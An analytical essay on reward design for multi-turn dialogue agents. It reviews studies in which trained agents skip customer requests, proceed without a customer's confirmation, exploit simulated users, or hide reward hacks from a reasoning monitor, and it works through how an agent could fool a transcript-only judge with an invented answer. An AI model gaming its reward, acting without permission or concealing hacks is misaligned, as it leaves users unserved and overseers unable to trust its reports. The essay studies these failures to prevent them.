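On 12 test scenarios, the agent chose the right tool in 75% of calls before it trained against the misleading customer and in 100% afterward. The share of calls that passed every test rose from 25% to 50%, while the share that failed outright stayed at 33%. In 17% of the final calls, the agent still didn't begin with the identity check. The remaining failures involved procedure and conversation quality, but the paper doesn't report separately on calls that ended too soon.

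Before this training, the agent sometimes transferred customers to a human when it could have filed their dispute itself. This resembles skipping a request, although the customer still reaches someone who can help. Narayanan and colleagues point to an imbalance in the tasks. Of the 78 types of request, 38 should go to a human, so a transfer is often a good guess.

The paper also mentions "mode collapse" early in training but doesn't describe what the agent did. The agent could have been hanging up, transferring everyone or doing something else. The researchers didn't train a version without the ending bonus or the deductions, so the effect of the bonus and deductions is unknown.

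### Rewards for individual turns

Since basic GRPO gives the same credit to every turn of a conversation, designers often add rewards for particular actions. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tried this on τ-bench's airline tasks. They began with values that seemed reasonable:

| What the agent does in a turn | Reward |
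|---|---|
| Makes a tool call that matches the answer key exactly | 1.0 |
| Makes a call that partly matches | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Looks something up | 0.3 |
| Makes some other change to the database | 0.1 |
| Only sends a message | 0 |
| Makes a call that returns an error | −0.1 |
| Repeats a call | −0.2 |

With these rewards, a 30-billion-parameter model passed 54% of its test conversations, down from 58% before reinforcement learning. It passed 68% when it learned from the outcome alone.

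One problem was the reward for look-ups. The agent has to look up bookings whether or not the conversation succeeds, so look-ups hardly predict success. In failed conversations, the negative advantage from the outcome outweighed the small reward for a look-up, so training discouraged look-ups even though the agent needed them.

Modecrua and colleagues then recalibrated the rewards using 5,952 recorded training conversations. They measured how strongly each kind of action was associated with success, adjusted its reward to match, and checked that the resulting advantages pointed in the intended direction. The reward for look-ups fell from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for incorrect database changes from 0.1 to −0.1. They also scored each turn by the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, with γ = 0.9, and reduced the weight of the separate outcome advantage to 0.3. The new version passed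 69.5% of its tests.

The 14-point gap between the first per-turn rewards and the outcome-only reward is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers estimate that 70% of it came from a lower learning rate, only 5% from advantages that pointed the wrong way, and the rest from training effort spent on uninformative turns. The final version's lead over the outcome-only reward is 1.5 points, or about three of the 200 test conversations. The researchers describe the training and test tasks as separate, but the two sets probably overlap because the test, τ²-bench, kept the original airline tasks.

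The zero reward for sending a message is the most relevant to skipped requests. If a passenger asks about the baggage allowance, the agent may be able to answer without a tool call, and neither the turn rewards nor the final database comparison rewards it for answering. The discount then makes answering slightly worse than not answering. If one correct tool call would complete the task, making it immediately gives that turn a score of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Answering the question first gives 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is 10% lower. Modecrua and colleagues didn't test whether their agent learned to skip such questions.

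In one of their examples, a customer wants to cancel two reservations and change a third. The untrained model takes 56 turns and gets the tool calls wrong. The trained model takes 28 turns, cancels one reservation, searches for a direct flight and matches the answer key. The airline's rules may well forbid the customer's other requests. But the score doesn't depend on whether the agent explained this, and the published excerpt lists only its tool calls, so we can't tell whether it did.

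### Restarting from a milestone

Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant trained on tasks with a more complete check. A task may require a database change, a refusal with a reason, or an honest statement that the service isn't available. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, looks for unauthorised changes, and checks the conversation against a list of written requirements. Scoring purely informational requests depends on that list. This should prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing, which was possible on some τ-bench tasks.

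The wording of each requirement still matters, because the scorer records only violations and skips any requirement whose preconditions aren't met. An assistant that never gave a price would pass a rule that every price it gives must be correct. The designer would also need a rule that the assistant must give the price when the user asks.

Training uses the check at three levels. The dialogue level compares complete conversations, and the turn level scores a single decision, such as which tool to use or how to word a reply. The middle level uses milestones, which are important intermediate points in a task. When the assistant reaches one, the program saves the conversation and the database, runs several continuations from there, and compares how they end.

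Milestones could be particularly useful for reducing skipped requests. Suppose an assistant books the right restaurant in only one of eight attempts. Comparing whole conversations then mostly teaches it how to book. But if the program restarts it eight times from just after a correct booking, the continuations may differ mainly in whether the assistant gives the phone number. The advantage then depends on that choice, provided the check covers the phone number. A milestone requires successful tool calls, so answering a question in words doesn't create one.

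The new assistant completed 82.0% of tasks in a spoken version of τ-bench, up from 78.4% for its predecessor. The developers changed much else between the two versions, so it's unclear whether the milestones caused the gain. They also don't report unanswered questions separately.

In another experiment, they reduced the assistant's reward when it sent more search queries than a judge considered necessary, and also removed near-duplicate queries from the training data. The average number of queries fell from 4.37 to 1.05, close to the minimum of one, although the judge could allow up to five. They didn't run the searches in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant's answers became less complete.

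### Conversations that run too long

The best-documented failure of these agents is continuing a conversation too long, rather than ending it early. Bao and colleagues trained small language models to book restaurants, hotels and trains, with a limit of 16 agent turns. To imitate users who don't get all their information across, they replaced 40% of the simulated user's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech.

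In about 70% of the training conversations under plain GRPO, the agent repeated an earlier tool call exactly. Of these, 77–84% reached the turn limit, compared with 27–41% of conversations without a repeat. They also scored lower, at 35–38% compared with 53–61%. The researchers say the model repeated calls because it had become very sure of its choices and nothing in the conversation recorded that the earlier call had failed. They don't report how often this happened with users whose messages came through clearly.

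An outcome-only reward does little to break such a loop, because failing after 16 turns earns the same reward as failing after three. Bao and colleagues instead have the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what information is missing and what it has already tried. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. A turn that leads to success gets more credit than one that starts a loop from the same point, and a turn that leads to success in fewer turns gets even more.

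This raised the smaller model's success rate with partly inaudible users from 72.0% with plain GRPO to 76.8%. Fewer training conversations reached the turn limit, but the agent repeated tool calls as often as before.

Reinforcement learning can also help most in longer conversations. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after training on coding, database, tool-use and game tasks. The trained models did much better when they had plenty of turns, but their advantage shrank under a low turn limit and sometimes reversed. They were better mainly at recovering from mistakes. These tasks don't involve customers with several questions, but the result suggests that if a company trains an agent with a high turn limit and deploys it with a low one, requests could go unanswered even if the agent never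 ends the conversation itself.

### Learning the simulator's habits

An agent can also become too well adapted to its simulated user. Zeng and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. They set the user's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to 0.1 for one version and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the more predictable user earned more reward in training.

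They then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the user. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable user peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user eventually overtook it. The first agent's score didn't fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in testing as well as in training.

Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking", and suggest that the agent learned to phrase its messages in ways that drew out hints or favourable replies. They infer this from the scores and don't print any conversations that show it. Overfitting to one model's writing style could produce the same pattern.

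The results also don't show that the agent learned to make the user leave early. It would have had little reason to, because the reward depends on how closely the database matches the target, and the database won't match if the conversation ends before the work is done.

### A step that training removed

Bao and colleagues' experiments on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the reward checks the final database, come closest to measuring skipped requests. When the inaudible-speech marker replaced a customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained model asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After training with users whose speech was always audible, it went ahead in 78%.

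During that training, the agent never had to handle a missing answer, and the reward didn't depend on whether it had permission. An extra question would only have made the conversation longer. Bao and colleagues warn that agents that act without confirmation could harm people who describe their needs less completely.

Here the agent left out a question of its own, not an answer to the customer's, and it didn't end the conversation early. But the database comparison in the same reward can also miss whether the agent answered a customer's question in words. Training may have more trouble removing these answers, because a customer who gets no answer can ask again. In the confirmation test, the simulated customer believed that the agent had heard the "yes", so it had no reason to object.

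## What general problem is this a case of, and can any reward avoid it?

The retail agent that went ahead without a customer's "yes" and the restaurant system that skips a phone number have the same fault. The designer cares about several things, but the reward counts only some of them. When rewarded and unrewarded goals compete for a limited resource, such as turns in a conversation, training shifts that resource towards the rewarded ones.

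A measure that people try hard to improve tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure. This broader problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

An omission does little harm without competition, for example when the system can give the phone number in the same turn as the booking.

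### How bad can an omission get?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person is better off whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same. Raising an attribute uses some of a limited resource, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot keeps improving its objective as long as the resource allows.

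Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute is above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state isn't final.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The four values can't go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. They start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16. The best state is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only the first two ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. The total may well rise before it falls, so early results can look like a success.

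The second theorem shows that the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any level you name, provided that the minimum value of some attribute left out of the reward is low enough. The theorem also requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this second condition holds, because each further gain in revenue is worth less and takes more from everything else.

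The first theorem fits dialogue well. The attributes are a correct booking, answered requests and saved turns. A booking-only reward with a turn penalty includes only the first and third. Skipping an answer always saves a turn, so the best policy under this reward answers no requests.

The second theorem doesn't carry over, because skipping requests can cause only a limited loss. Suppose a booking is worth 10 to the user and each of two answers is worth 3. A policy that skips both answers still delivers 10 of the possible 16, and further training can't make it skip more because there are no other answers to skip. The conversation also starts with nothing answered, so skipping a request doesn't take away anything the user already had. An agent that can change a database is riskier, because its reward also omits other customers' bookings and it could do much more damage to those.

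The model also differs from the booking task in that the robot can always raise its score by using a little more of the resource, whereas a booking is either right or wrong. Once the system has made the booking, saving a turn can only reduce the turn penalty or the discount on the reward. Without either, the policy gains nothing by skipping the phone number. The turn penalty and the discount therefore create the competition that the theorem assumes.

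Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to stop the robot from changing anything that isn't part of its objective. That protects other customers' bookings, but it doesn't get a user's request for a phone number answered, because the request starts out unanswered and ignoring it changes nothing.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each step, the person picks the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, lets the robot improve those for a short time, and then picks again. For a dialogue system, this would mean training for a while, finding out which requests the system is missing, adding them to the completion signal and training again. The proof holds only if the robot changes the world a little between revisions and wastes nothing. Thousands of training conversations between checks may be too large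 a change.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise however the optimisation goes. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, there is at least one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Ties are allowed.

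Their first example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot and the owner never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders. If it counts only the attic, the robot should prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the opposite. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out if all of them together matter less than any one thing left in.

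By that test, a booking-only reward looks safe for the restaurant task, because the booking is worth 10 and the two answers together are worth 6. The table shows this check with the PyDial reward of 20 for success, on the assumption that the user doesn't mind extra turns.

| Policy | Turns | Value to the user | Booking-only reward | Same reward, −1 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always books correctly, answers nothing | 4 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
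| Always books correctly, answers both | 6 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Never books, answers both | 5 | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| Books correctly 90% of the time, answers both | 6 | 15 | 18 | 12 |

Without the turn penalty, the first three policies produce no reversal. The first two tie, and adding the penalty then puts the worse one ahead. The last policy produces a reversal even without the penalty. A perfect booker that answers nothing earns 20 and a slightly unreliable system that answers everything earns 18, although the user is much better off with the unreliable system.

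The last row is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero meets the first condition because it preserves the ranking, whereas dropping a request changes it.

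The reason is that an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions rank any policies differently, and every small adjustment to the policy's action probabilities is available, then some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum, or only at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because there is still room for small adjustments in every direction. But for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a task with finitely many states, there is always some unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one, although a designer may not find it useful.

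### What the theorem means for a real reward

Knowing that a reward is hackable is much less useful than it seems for predicting whether a particular system will skip requests. A reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true objective, even if both policies are terrible and training would never produce either.

Even the full success check is hackable, because a correct booking with one missing answer scores lower than saying *bye* at once, although any user would prefer the booking. The best policy under this reward still books the table and answers both questions, as the designer wanted. This wrong ranking matters only if the policy can't complete the whole task and has to choose between incomplete attempts.

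Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which researchers wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. More recently, the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents took a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

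*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking that is more useful to a designer. It starts from a base policy, which for dialogue could be one that imitates human conversations, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. A reward can avoid this, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, for the repaired rewards its method produces.

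But passing does not guarantee that requests get answered. With the values above, a base policy that answers both questions but books correctly only 30% of the time is worth 9 to the user. A trained policy that always books and never answers is worth 10, so it counts as an improvement even though the user doesn't get the phone number.

### What economists advise

Employers have the same difficulty with people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for scores may lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging those qualities.

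Suppose a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The worker adds effort to each task until the pay for a little more equals the personal cost of providing it. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so the worker does it only up to the point where more would be a burden. A bonus on the measured task makes the worker do more of it. If the two tasks compete, this makes each bit of effort on the other more tiring, so the worker cuts back there. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

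α = B₁ − B₂k

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is the effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. (In the paper, k is a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost function, and a worker who dislikes risk gets a smaller rate.) If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 8 and k is one half, the best bonus is 1. An employer who looked only at the measured task would have set it at 5.

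Holmstrom and Milgrom's closest parallel to a turn penalty is a clause in a building contract that rewards finishing on time. Such clauses are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling, even though delays are hard on homeowners. They argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while homeowners have trouble measuring courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the unmeasured part is essential and competes with punctuality for the builder's attention, the best contract pays a fixed price with no reward for speed.

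The formula applies loosely to the turn penalty. Saving turns is the measured task, answering requests is the unmeasured one, and k is the share of saved turns that would otherwise have gone to an answer. Suppose saving a turn is worth 1 to the user and an answer is worth 3. If one saved turn in five comes from a skipped answer and the rest come from cutting needless questions, the best penalty is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. If half come from skipped answers, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean rewarding the system for extra turns. That would encourage stalling, so the practical choice is a penalty of zero.

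The turn penalty also needs to be smaller when the check on requests is weak. If the check catches only 2% of missing answers, answering increases the agent's expected return under the PyDial reward only if the turn penalty is below 0.4. The limit falls to 0.2 once the benchmark's discounting is included, because discounting also penalizes extra turns.

The advice assumes an agent like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who is willing to do a certain amount of decent work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. A reinforcement-learning policy that starts from random behaviour has no such tendency. With no penalty and no check on requests, it gets the same reward whether it answers or not, and may do either. A language model, or a policy that began by imitating people, is more like the builder because it already tends to answer questions. Removing the pressure to be brief could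 be enough to preserve that habit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can use rules in place of incentives, and they find rules most useful when performance is hard to measure. A dialogue system's designer could similarly block *bye* while the state shows an open request. The policy could still end the dialogue before answering a request that the speech recogniser missed, or waste turns until it reaches the limit.

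### Hacking or failing to learn

Not every skipped request is reward hacking. In reward hacking, the policy scores well on the proxy but badly on what the designer wants. A policy that scores badly on both has failed to learn. GP-MBCM's three-turn conversations are an example of this failure, since they earned far less than PPO's longer ones under the same reward that supposedly encouraged short conversations.

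Whether a policy is reward hacking sometimes depends on what the designer intended. In the Cambridge restaurant domain with corrupted input, DQN earned more reward than the hand-written rules despite failing slightly more users, because its conversations were a turn and a half shorter. Under this reward, 20 saved turns make up for one failed conversation. This is mild reward hacking if the 20 was just copied from an earlier paper, but not if the designer actually accepts that trade-off.

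An agent that at first fails to learn can also start hacking its reward later. Skalse and colleagues note that better optimisation often changes behaviour abruptly, and that in some experiments the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A reward for booking alone might look harmless for months because the policy is still learning to book, but once it books reliably, it can only score higher by not answering users' questions.

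### Is a complete success check enough?

An obvious objection to this theory is that the user in a restaurant conversation wants only a handful of things, and the simulator already has them on a list, so the reward can check every one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody can write the full list of what people value, and that assumption doesn't hold for a simulated user.

That reply is mostly right for simulated tasks. A full check with a sensible balance between success and turns makes answering the best policy, even if the theorem implies reversed pairs elsewhere. The results on more detailed rewards are consistent with this, since a plain success reward did at least as well as the turn-level alternatives in the GPT-2 experiment.

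When a judge has to check real conversations, penalizing each missing answer it detects can teach the policy to answer, but also to hide missing answers from the judge. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small experimental training run, separate from any production model, put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Mentions of hacking fell by 61% while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

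The dialogue equivalent would be an invented phone number. Suppose the database has no number for the restaurant, and a judge that reads only the transcript accepts a made-up one 80% of the time but marks "I couldn't find it" as a missing answer. Under the PyDial reward, before turn penalties, the honest reply receives 0 and the invented number has an expected reward of 16. Adding a failure penalty of 40 widens the gap from 16 points to 48.

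This is an argument about what the check looks at, and I don't think it counts against penalties as such.

If the check compares the number with the database and accepts an honest report that there is no number, the agent earns 20 for reporting honestly and nothing for inventing one. A larger penalty for failure then increases the advantage of honesty.

Some requests, such as whether a restaurant is quiet enough for a hearing-aid user, have no matching database entry, so the designer has to rely on a judge's opinion. It is then safer to keep the penalty modest and have people read and score a sample of conversations without using those scores in the reward, since training can't teach a policy to satisfy a check that doesn't affect its reward.
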